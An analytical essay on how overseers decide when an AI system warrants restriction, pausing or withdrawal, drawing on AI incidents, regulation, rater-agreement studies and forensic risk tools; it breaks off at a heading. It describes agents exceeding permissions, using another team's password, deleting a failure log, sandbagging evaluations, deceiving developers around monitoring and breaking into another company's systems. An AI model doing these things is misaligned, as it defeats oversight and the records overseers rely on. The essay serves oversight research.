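# Structured assessment tools for deciding when an AI system warrants intervention

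## What an intervention threshold is and who applies it

People who oversee AI systems have to decide when the evidence about a system is bad enough to act on. Increasingly, the system is an AI agent, a language model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, using direct access to files, accounts and other software.

Suppose a company runs an agent to manage its cloud servers. Before release, testers gave it two hundred tasks, and in three of them it exceeded the permissions they had set. In the two months since, staff have filed two incident reports. In one, the agent used another team's password to finish a job. In the other, it deleted the log of a failed job. Nobody lost any data, and customers noticed nothing. An assessor (a person who judges whether evidence of this kind calls for action) must use the test results and the two reports to say whether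 the agent may keep running.

An intervention threshold is the point at which the evidence about an AI system justifies acting on it, for example by restricting, pausing or withdrawing it. Two careful assessors can read the same evidence and disagree about whether the system has reached that point. A structured assessment tool, an idea from older fields, might reduce such disagreement. It specifies what every assessor must consider and record, but leaves the final decision to judgment instead of a formula. Partial forerunners exist for AI, but the complete tool is still a proposal. Whether it is a good proposal depends first on what the assessor is deciding.

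### The ladder of interventions

There are usually more options than keeping an AI system running unchanged or shutting it down. The mildest is closer scrutiny, such as more tests, fuller logs, or having a person read a larger share of the system's work. A stronger step is to add safeguards, such as a classifier (a model that screens requests or outputs) or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Restricting access leaves the system running, but for fewer people or with fewer tools. A pause stops its use or development for a time, retraining changes the model itself, and withdrawal removes access for everyone.

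Real interventions combine these steps. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people and institutions halt AI systems, describes one case. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models, by barring foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after the company had trained a classifier that blocked the known way around the safeguards.

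That August, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability. Its "pause" applied only to internal activities that did not meet stronger security controls. OpenAI moved Astra into isolated test environments with limited network and tool access and continued developing it.

An assessor who concludes that "action is warranted" still has to name the step. She should also name the conditions for undoing it, which Perez observes are almost entirely neglected in existing rules on stopping AI. For the server agent, a sensible answer might be to let it run but cut off its access to other teams' passwords until someone has explained the deleted log.

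### A verdict on a product and a halt in mid-task

An intervention threshold can apply to two very different kinds of decision. The first is whether a company may keep offering a model or product. People decide this over days or weeks, using test results, incident reports and argument. The second is whether to stop a running agent before it takes a particular action, such as making a payment that nobody authorized. This decision may have to be made within seconds, so software will often make it by applying a rule that someone wrote in advance.

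A minor accident in 2016 shows the difference between halting a system in mid-action and intervening at the level of the product. A security robot patrolling a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a child, who came away with a scrape and some bruises. The robot resumed its patrol once the path was clear. Perez records this as an incident with no stop at all, because nothing interrupted the harm while it was happening. That is the right description of a mid-action halt, but the mall did intervene at the product level by docking its robots within days.

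An AI agent's model only produces text. A separate program holds the password and makes the call that turns that text into an action, so someone can stop the action without the model's cooperation by revoking a credential or closing an account. But an agent runs in several places at once. Perez counts at least six sites for a halt: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips beneath them and the power supply. Each gives only a partial stop. If someone cuts off one tool, the program may try another, and instructions that the model issued before it was stopped may still go through. No halt can recall e-mails or payments that the agent has already sent.

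Acting early matters because agents in realistic settings tend to drift into violations through a series of plausible steps. Perez cites an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. This is encouraging, but such a monitor can only work once somebody has decided what counts as a violation.

A structured assessment tool is suited to judging the product as a whole, not to deciding whether to halt the agent during a task, because nobody can fill in a form between two tool calls. The assessment can still use the record of how often the monitor halted the agent as evidence, and it has to cover whether the monitor's rule for halting is any good.

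### Capability, risk and behavior

An assessor can define a threshold by what a system can do, how much harm it is likely to cause, or what it has already done.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers further safeguards or restrictions. For the server agent, it might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without help. Capability thresholds are attractive because testers can look for an ability before anyone comes to harm. But an ability may never lead to harm where the system runs, and a test can miss it. In some experiments that Perez reviews, models deliberately did badly on tests where a high score would have kept them from release, a practice known as sandbagging.

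Estimated risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm with the safeguards in place, is closer to what the assessor wants to know but much harder to determine. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, risk estimates for the most advanced models are mostly qualitative. Where developers give numbers, these often come from expert opinion, whereas nuclear engineers can draw on records of how often components have failed.

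The new laws often set thresholds based on observed behavior. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require a developer to report cases in which a frontier model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring. The duty applies only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Vietnam's AI law goes beyond reporting and requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Evidence from observed behavior is hard to dispute, but it comes late, and a clean record is limited evidence of safety. Perez, following the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, notes that a more capable system may confine itself to misconduct that nobody would catch. A drop in incidents could therefore mean that the danger has become harder to detect.

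Developers mostly combine capability and risk in a fixed order, a pattern the Frontier Model Forum describes. The developer first checks whether the model has reached an "enabling" capability, one that could make extreme harm possible if the model were released without additional safeguards. One example, from Meta, is PhD-level proficiency in biology, in a scenario about biological weapons. If the model has reached such a capability, the developer can still release it or train it further, provided the safeguards are sufficient. To judge this, the developer weighs the measured capability, how well the safeguards are likely to work, and how well society could withstand the harm.

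The argument for this if-then structure is that developers can wait to adopt heavy safeguards until a model needs them, and have a concrete trigger for when it does. Based on the Forum's own evidence, I think the drawback is significant, because the hard judgment moves to the second step, where no test score can settle it.

The baseline for comparison is also unsettled. A model that gives an attacker modest help may count as too dangerous if the baseline is a fixed date such as 2023, even though it adds almost nothing to what rival models already offer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that comparing models with their rivals invites "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, add up to a large one.

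In the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government and Anthropic could have agreed on every fact and still disagreed about whether the models had crossed a threshold. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards, which concerns the second step. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that no one had shown any harm. The point about other models concerns the baseline, and the point about harm depends on a threshold based on observed behavior.

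### Who can intervene

An assessor's judgment stops an AI system only if someone with the power to intervene acts on it. The developer has the most direct control because it can change the model, and usually the servers that run it, at any time. A deployer, a company that uses the model in its own product or operations, controls the agent's tools and permissions. It can suspend its own use of the model but not anyone else's. Outside evaluators can test a system and publish what they find. METR and Redwood Research did so in August 2026, after about 700 OpenAI agents under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion long before then with its own defenses, without knowing where it came from.

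To see who stops harmful systems in practice, Perez had two language models from rival companies classify incidents from a public database of AI harms, and settled disagreements under rules fixed in advance. Of 1,213 incidents, 241 involved a stop. Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product, accounted for 76 of these, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, platforms or cloud providers for 34, and technical cutoffs inside the system for 32. The database includes only publicly reported cases, and stops that avert harm seldom make the news, so the true share of stops may well be higher. Only about a tenth of the incidents involved agents.

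Among regulators, the European Commission has the most explicit powers over general-purpose models, the broadly capable models on which others build products. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission may make escalating requests of a provider: to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk that an official evaluation has found to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers there.

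So far the Commission has used only its milder powers. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office may evaluate a model itself if the answers fall short. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, via AFP, as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. More questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed. By December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said formal proceedings were coming, but the Commission confirmed only the information requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.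 The Act exempts research activities, and the agents escaped during testing.

Taking a model off the market is also different from halting a system that is running. Perez examined forty laws, standards and corporate frameworks and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to systems in operation. In the EU, the deployer has the duty to suspend a running high-risk system. The "stop" button that the Act requires is for the deployer's human overseer, and no public authority may press it. These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

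The United States has no comparable law. The June order against Anthropic was an export-control measure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a system after a defined incident, but Congress had not passed it when Perez wrote in October.

Legal authority alone would not be enough to stop agents. In 632 of the incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that something it required was missing. Legal authority was missing in 506 of them. In 30 of the 35 that involved agents, however, the technical means did not exist. The overall figure depends heavily on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, and 35 cases is a small sample.

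Where a duty to stop exists, the party under the duty often decides whether it applies. Perez calls this the "self-judging trigger". An EU deployer will have to suspend a high-risk system when it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk, but the deployer itself judges whether it has such a reason. The EU's voluntary code of practice likewise leaves developers to decide whether the risks of their own models are acceptable. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter that makes a similar complaint about providers' self-declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. Until the EU has that capacity, much depends on how assessors inside these companies reach their conclusions and whether they leave a record that an outsider could follow.

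### Reliability and validity

A tool for such assessors has to be reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which different assessors reach the same rating from the same material. Validity is the degree to which a rating reflects what it is meant to measure and supports the decision based on it.

A tool that only counted the past month's incident reports on an agent would be perfectly reliable, since everyone would get the same number, but close to worthless as a measure of danger. The number rises with the number of users and with how diligently staff file reports. Twenty complaints about slow replies would outweigh one deleted log, and an agent that hid its failures well would get the best score. The European Commission has had a similar problem. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive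 vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that it had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture. She said that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

Reliability still matters, because a rating that depends on who made it is a poor guide to the system. But raters can agree and still be wrong. Perez, a law professor, reviewed 24 incidents on which both language models had agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious cases, and changed the classification in five. A check that looked only for disagreement would have flagged none of the 24. The sample was not random, so the result is not a general error rate, and Perez's own readings could also be wrong.

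## How much assessors of AI systems disagree

A structured assessment tool is worth building only if assessors disagree a good deal without one. The closest evidence comes from four studies published in 2026. Their raters judged things like one action by an agent or one answer from a chatbot, not whether to restrict or withdraw a whole system. Raters barely agreed in two of the studies, and agreed fairly well on some questions in the other two.

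### Agreement beyond chance

How often two assessors give the same answer is a misleading measure of agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, as it usually is when they are looking for rare misconduct.

Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three annotators read the record of an agent fixing a bug in astropy, a software package for astronomers. The agent took 56 actions, and the annotators flagged those at which they thought someone should have interrupted it. Annotator A flagged 8 actions and annotator B flagged 6, with 3 in common. Both left 45 actions unflagged, so they agreed on 48 of the 56, or 86%. This figure is weak evidence of agreement about when to intervene, because an annotator who flagged nothing would also have agreed with A on 48 actions.

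Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement two people would reach by luck if each flagged actions at random, at their own usual rate:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.857, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A flagged 8 of 56 actions and B flagged 6 of 56, so by chance both would flag an action with probability 8/56 × 6/56 = 0.015, and both would pass over it with probability 48/56 × 50/56 = 0.765. These sum to pₑ = 0.781, so kappa is (0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or 0.35, which means A and B achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

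Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With a third annotator, C, each action yields three pairs of judgments, for a total of 168. The two judgments differed in 46 pairs (27.4%), compared with the 28.7% expected if everyone's flags were shuffled at random. Alpha is therefore 0.05. Krippendorff considers data with an alpha below 0.667 too unreliable for even tentative conclusions.

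Researchers often measure agreement on numerical ratings with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from the raters. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. The ICC depends on how varied the material is. If all the answers are about equally good, the real differences are small, so the ICC can be low even when the raters always give similar scores.

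### When to interrupt an agent

Modgil's annotators used the same written rubric and worked without seeing one another's answers. They could interrupt the agent by telling it to pause, to reflect on alternatives, or to clarify what it was unsure about. Under the rubric, interrupting was supposed to be the exception.

| Pair | Actions flagged | Flagged by both | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
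| A and B | 8 and 6 | 3 | 86% | 0.35 |
| A and C | 8 and 15 | 3 | 70% | 0.09 |
| B and C | 6 and 15 | 0 | 63% | −0.18 |

The three annotators never all flagged the same action. Of the 23 actions flagged, 17 were flagged by only one annotator. The annotators also disagreed about what kind of interruption the agent needed. Annotator C asked for clarification at 13 actions and never for a pause, while annotator A used all three kinds. Alpha was 0.23 for "reflect" and −0.11 for "clarify".

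Even explaining the task was difficult. One annotator at first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, apparently because they had labeled what kind of step each action was. Modgil discarded those answers and had the annotator start again with clearer instructions.

Three people using the same rubric found no action that they all thought worth stopping. But they rated only one run, so a small change could move the figures a lot. If A and B had shared two flags instead of three, their kappa would have fallen from 0.35 to 0.19. The agent also fixed the bug in the end, so there may have been no moment that clearly called for an interruption. People might agree much more about an agent that is about to delete a database.

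Modgil looked for an automatic trigger that matched human judgment, but none of the four types he tried matched it well. One type used software that estimates how frustrated a human programmer would be in the agent's place, and fired when the estimate passed a fixed level. On all five runs tested, the estimate passed that level between the 12th and 21st action and stayed above it. Triggers of this type fired on between 39% and 83% of all actions, too often to identify a particular moment for intervention. Modgil first attributed this to agents not recovering from difficulty as people do. He has since withdrawn that explanation, because the software had no rule that could register a recovery and its built-in decay never ran. The firing rates are still valid, and they show the risk of tying an alarm to a running total.

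He also gave the human rubric to LLM judges, language models that rate another system's behavior. The smallest never flagged anything. Larger ones did, but in the main comparison their best F1 score against one annotator's flags was 0.22. (F1 combines missed flags and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Scored in a similar way, but on location alone, annotator B reached only 0.43 against annotator A.

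### Psychiatrists rating chatbots

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts agree in mental health, where a bad answer from a chatbot can contribute to a death. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 answers from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists rated every answer without knowing which model had written it. They used eight five-point scales, including the severity of possible harm, empathy, and how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI. Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practicing on sample answers.

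The ICC for a single rater was below 0.40 on every scale, ranging from 0.09 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.30 for active listening. It was 0.19 for severity of harm and 0.16 for likelihood of harm, the two scales closest to what an assessor of AI risk has to judge.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about the answers that could do the most harm. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points on answers that might encourage suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.46 points for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale, but chance would not easily explain it.

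The low ICCs overstate how much the psychiatrists disagreed. One psychiatrist averaged more than 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales, and when ratings vary this little, an ICC can be low even if the raters mostly agree. But a narrow range cannot explain the disagreement on the boundaries scale, where psychiatrist A averaged 3.8 and psychiatrist C averaged 2.1.

Interviews after the rating explained that gap. C gave a high mark only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a 2. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A rated 4 for boundaries.

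The three also differed in their general priorities. A looked first for anything that could directly hurt someone. B cared whether the person would keep talking and seek help, and so counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. C worried about advice that suits one culture but fails in another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from differing clinical principles, and doubt that more training or discussion would remove it.

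The evidence is strong for the boundaries scale but weaker for the other scales, because the psychiatrists described their principles only after they had finished rating, and people are good at finding a principle behind what they have already done. None of them rated the same answer twice, so some of what looks like a clash of principles could be inconsistency in their own ratings.

### Where raters agreed better

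*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave at a risky moment. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight that turns out to be running an intensive-care monitor. The test stops at such a point and has the agent produce its next thought and action. To check the scoring, three people independently labeled each of 243 samples. Their overall agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.742, above Krippendorff's minimum.

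The annotators agreed more on whether the action was safe or unsafe (alpha = 0.759) than on how far the agent's written reasoning recognized the risk, which they graded on four levels (alpha = 0.512). Shang and colleagues therefore base their main conclusions on the agents' actions and use the reasoning grades only as a diagnostic.

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, found a similar split in ratings of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Five raters, who assessed 73 answers between them, agreed moderately well on whether an answer was sycophantic but poorly on how sycophantic it was. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.58 for the yes-or-no verdict and 0.21 for severity on a five-point scale. The yes-or-no figure falls to 0.52 if it includes a pair that Keough left out because one rater had given the same label to every answer both had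 rated.

Keough acknowledges that the panel was hardly independent, since he and three members of his family were among the raters. That may well have raised the agreement. But he had deliberately picked answers that an LLM judge had scored inconsistently, which should have lowered it.

### What made the difference

No one has varied one feature of these studies while holding the others fixed, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Expertise was probably not decisive, since the psychiatrists were highly qualified but still agreed poorly.

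Part of the difference in kappa arises because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. In AURA-Eval, pairs of annotators gave the same answer about safety 89% of the time, barely more often than the 86% for Modgil's A and B. But safe and unsafe actions were both common in the AURA-Eval samples, so chance accounted for less of the agreement. If A and B had agreed on 89% of actions while flagging as rarely as they did, their kappa would have been about 0.49. An assessor who reads through weeks of ordinary behavior for a few bad actions should likewise expect low kappas, even from careful colleagues.

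Agreement also depends on what assessors are asked. AURA-Eval's annotators judged one action at a point someone else had chosen, and the test defines "unsafe" using a written description of the risk in that scenario. The LLM judges received this description when they rated safety. If the human annotators had it too, they were spared the hardest part of the work, which is identifying the risk. Modgil's annotators had to find the problem themselves and decide when it had become bad enough. For the server agent in the earlier example, "did it use a password that nobody had given it?" resembles the AURA-Eval question, while "is its conduct worrying?" is closer to Modgil's.

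Coarser scales also seem to improve agreement. Raters agreed more when judging safe or unsafe than when choosing among four levels of awareness, and more on a yes-or-no verdict than on five levels of sycophancy. Some of this may be an artifact, because the basic form of kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as no closer than ratings of 1 and 5. But a yes-or-no rating cannot show that a system is getting close to a threshold.

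Written descriptions of the ratings, known as rating anchors, affect how raters use a scale. Keough's rubric for a five-point scale described only ratings 1, 3 and 5. When he had four language models from three companies score 1,200 answers for sycophancy, each model gave a 2 or a 4 in at most 3.3% of its ratings.

The same four models gave clean answers similar scores, with a gap of 0.14 points between the highest and lowest average. The gap was 1.66 points for moderately sycophantic answers and 0.63 for severely sycophantic ones. Scores have less room to differ at the ends of a scale, but the pattern still matters because the hard decisions concern systems between the extremes. A good average level of agreement may therefore hide poor agreement near the threshold for intervention.

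### Strictness, particular cases and inconsistency

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same problem, and classify it by source.

Some of the disagreement arises because one assessor is stricter overall than another, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call level noise. Among the psychiatrists, A gave a higher rating than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. An organization can detect level noise by having all its assessors rate some of the same cases and comparing their averages.

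Pattern noise is disagreement over particular cases. It can persist between assessors who are equally strict on average, so it needs a different remedy from differences in strictness. Among Modgil's annotators, C flagged 15 actions and B flagged 6, with no overlap. If C had simply been stricter, C's flags should have included most of B's. Telling C to be more lenient would have reduced the number of flags without making the two agree. They would have had to discuss what each of them was looking for.

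Occasion noise is inconsistency within one assessor, who might judge the same incident report differently on Monday and on Friday. Measuring it requires people to rate the same material twice without remembering their first answer. Neither Modgil nor Jafari and colleagues had people do this.

Inconsistency is easy to measure in language models, and it is considerable. One of Modgil's LLM judges flagged 6 actions on one pass and 13 on another with identical settings. In Keough's comparison of four models, each model scored each answer three times. About two-thirds of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers, and the remaining third was noise. Of that noise, 46% came from the same model scoring the same answer differently when it repeated the task. The rest came from differences between the models, in overall strictness and in how they scored particular answers. It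 is unknown whether human assessors would show a similar split.

### How much averaging helps

An obvious response to noise is to ask several assessors and average their ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of such an average:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, k is the number of raters and R is the reliability of their average. On the psychiatrists' scale for boundaries, r was 0.087, so with k = 3, R = 3 × 0.087 / (1 + 2 × 0.087), or about 0.22. Jafari and colleagues report 0.223 for the averaged ratings, which is still poor.

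The improvement is small because the individual ratings contained so little signal. An ICC of 0.087 means that the noise is about 10.5 times as large as the real variation between answers. Averaging three raters divides the noise by three, which leaves it 3.5 times as large. By the same formula, it would take seven psychiatrists to reach 0.40, the bottom of the range conventionally called fair, and sixteen to reach 0.60, a number few companies will convene to decide whether an agent should keep its passwords.

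Asking one assessor several times is cheaper than asking several assessors but helps less, because it reduces only that assessor's own inconsistency. Keough estimates that taking the majority of three votes from a single LLM judge addresses only about half of the noise.

The formula also assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent and so tend to cancel out. The gap between A and C on boundaries didn't fit these assumptions, because the two psychiatrists applied different standards. When A gave an answer a 4 and C gave it a 2, the average was 3, which matched neither standard. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average steadier, but it would still depend on how many of them scored like A and how many like C.

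### Disagreement on principle

Noise is variation between judgments that ought to be the same. The disagreement between A and C was not noise, because they held different but defensible views of what users should be able to expect from a chatbot. A table of averages cannot distinguish an assessor who is strict on principle from one who is strict by temperament. Asking them for reasons reveals the difference, because an assessor with a principle can state it, apply it to a new case, and stick to it after hearing that colleagues disagree.

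Two assessors of the server agent might agree that it deleted the log of a failed job and that nobody lost any data, but disagree about whether to restrict it. One thinks any sign of concealment justifies restricting an agent, because oversight depends on reliable records. The other would restrict the agent only if it had caused harm or was likely to. More evidence about the log might not resolve their disagreement, and averaging their verdicts would hide it.

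A structured tool should make such a disagreement clear by separating the facts from the standard. In the dispute over boundaries, anyone can check whether an answer tells the user that it comes from an AI, so raters should agree on that almost perfectly. Whether every answer must do so is a policy question, but the psychiatrists' scale combined the two in one number. Jafari and colleagues regard the conflict as irreducible, and they may be right about the policy, but a scale that separated the questions would at least have shown that the psychiatrists were not disagreeing about what the answers contained.

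Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their framework before rating, and that researchers keep each framework's ratings separate. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a signal for more cautious behavior or human review. These recommendations make sense for training data but are less complete for overseeing AI systems, because an agent cannot both keep its access and lose it. If every assessor follows their own principle, the outcome depends on who is on duty. Someone with the authority has to choose the standard, and assessors who disagree with it should apply it and record their objection.

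Pressing too hard for agreement is risky. Jafari and colleagues kept their training session short partly because they feared that long discussion would lead the psychiatrists to conform to the group. An assessment tool could have the same effect. If kappa rises after a company adopts one, the assessors may be reading the evidence more alike, or they may just have learned which answer their colleagues expect. To tell which, the company would need to keep the ratings each assessor made alone, before any discussion.

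## Unaided judgment, formulas and structured judgment

If assessors disagree this much, a company could use a formula to decide instead. The formula might give the server agent two points each time it used a password nobody had given it and three points for each log it deleted, with its access restricted at five points. The agent has done each of these once, so its access would be restricted. Assessors who agreed on the facts would always reach the same decision.

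Psychologists have long disputed whether such decisions are also better. Much of the evidence concerns violence by prisoners and psychiatric patients, because courts and hospitals have to predict it and can check later who was violent.

### Meehl's argument

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl separated two tasks that experts tend to do together, gathering evidence and combining it. Some evidence needs a person to gather it, for example by noticing that a patient is evasive. But the person can record that observation as a rating and let a formula combine it with the other evidence. Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared formulas with clinicians. The formula did about as well or better in all but one, according to *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021).

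Psychologists call a method actuarial if it combines factors by a fixed formula, usually one fitted to past outcomes. In unaided judgment, the assessor chooses the factors and decides how to weigh them. In structured professional judgment, which dates from the 1990s, assessors rate a fixed set of evidence-based factors and then reach a reasoned overall judgment without adding up a score. In *Risk Assessment for Future Offending*, Heilbrun, Fairfax-Columbo and colleagues (2017) explain that these factors usually come from a review of existing research, whereas developers of an actuarial tool select and test theirs against known outcomes.

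Jennifer Skeem and John Monahan, in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (2011), place the methods on a continuum according to how far rules govern the process. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk assessments* (2025) notes that even actuarial tools often permit an override, which is a recorded decision to depart from the formula's risk level.

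The one certain advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. It may also weigh the evidence better than clinicians do, because its weights come from outcomes that clinicians seldom hear about. Two experiments that Viljoen and colleagues describe suggest that feedback on outcomes matters. In 2018, Dressel and Farid found that untrained people predicted whether real defendants would reoffend about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, but the participants learned after each judgment whether they had been right. When Lin and colleagues withheld that feedback in 2020, the tools did significantly better than the people. Assessors of AI systems mostly lack such feedback too, because if they restrict an agent, they never find out what it would have done otherwise.

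### How large the advantage is

Two large reviews made the advantage of formulas well known. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal*, a guide for forensic psychologists, gives their main figures. Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians, with a dramatic difference in roughly a third of the comparisons. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies and found an advantage of 13% overall and 17% for violent or criminal behavior.

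These averages cover many kinds of judgment, including vocational assessments. Each review included ten or fewer studies of offending, and those studies tested statistical models built for research rather than tools used in practice. Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence "not overwhelming".

Viljoen and colleagues searched the literature on offending in 2021 and found nine systematic reviews, none of which was based on head-to-head comparisons of tools and unaided judgment. They rated 89% of the 46 underlying studies of unaided judgment as at high risk of bias. In 41% of the studies, the researchers had inferred a prediction from a legal decision, such as a release, rather than asking anyone for one, although a judge may release someone because the jail is full.

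Some of these flaws favored the formulas. Most of the clinicians were making real decisions, so if one of them predicted violence and the staff then prevented it, the study counted the prediction as an error. Researchers made all the structured ratings, for research purposes only. Many of the statistical models had also never been tested on a new sample, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. The usual measure of accuracy in this field is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a 1994 analysis by Mossman, statistical models had an average AUC of 0.89 on the data used to build them and 0.71 on new data.

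*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a later paper from the same group (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), made the missing comparison by pooling 31 studies that had tested both the tools and unaided judgment, with 45,673 judgments between them. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgment did, and the result held after accounting for risk of bias. This is much better evidence than Meehl's followers had for most of the past seventy years, and it makes unaided judgment hard to defend where a tested tool exists.

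Tools that do better than unaided judgment still make many errors. Fazel and colleagues (2012) pooled results for 24,827 people and found that 41% of those whom tools for violent offending had classed as high risk went on to offend violently. A hospital that detained 100 such people would be detaining 59 who would not have done so. Heilbrun and colleagues report that, in the 1970s, clinicians using unaided judgment were wrong about roughly two-thirds of the people they expected to be violent. In more recent studies, they were wrong about 47%. The three figures come from populations with different rates of violence, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. But they support the criticism in *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* that it is too optimistic to call modern tools simply more accurate.

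The tools were better at identifying people who would not offend violently than those who would. Of those rated low risk, 91% did not offend violently, though this is partly because most people don't.

### The HCR-20

The best-known example of structured professional judgment is the HCR-20, now in its third version. Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)* describes it as the most commonly used violence risk tool in the world. Its 20 factors include ten "historical" items, such as earlier violence, employment and substance use; five "clinical" items about the last six months, such as insight and violent intent; and five "risk management" items about the coming six months, such as living situation and personal support.

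Suppose a patient assaulted two people while drunk, has been sober in hospital for a year, and is about to move in with a brother who drinks. The assessor gathers information from files, interviews and the family. She then rates whether each risk factor is present ("no", "partly" or "yes") and how relevant it is to this patient's violence (low, moderate or high). The *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) also lets her omit an item. The patient has trouble holding a job but has never been violent over work, so she rates that factor as present and of low relevance. She rates substance use as present and of high relevance.

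Next she writes a formulation, a short account of why he might be violent: when he drinks, he becomes suspicious and strikes first. She uses it to describe scenarios. In one, he starts drinking again within weeks and attacks his brother during a quarrel. In another, he lives elsewhere, stays sober and harms nobody. She bases a management plan on these scenarios, with different housing, alcohol tests, and a phone number for the brother to call. Finally, she gives a summary judgment, her overall conclusion after rating all the items. According to Gunenc (2025), it covers how severe and how imminent any future violence is likely to be.

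### Why assessors do not add up the items

The method's defenders tell assessors not to score each factor 0, 1 or 2 and add up the results, for several reasons. Adding the scores assumes that the factors are interchangeable. A patient who has told staff that he will kill his wife on release might score low on nearly everything else, but his low total would not justify discharging him. The scale also has no fixed unit. Even *Prospective observational cohort study of ‘treatment as usual’ over four years*, which tracked patients' scores on the second version as an outcome, cautions that they are not "units of meaningful change". *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, which analyzes a similar tool, adds that categories such as "high risk" should not be read as probabilities.

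A total also gives no guidance on what to do. Two patients with 24 points may need completely different plans.

Yet researchers usually add up the items. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* reviews 191 studies of the second version, 92% of which relied on summed scores. Of 21 studies of the third version, none examined the scenarios or the management plan. So the evidence that the HCR-20 works comes largely from using it contrary to its own method, and the steps that distinguish it from a formula are the ones researchers have studied least.

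### The dispute over the last step

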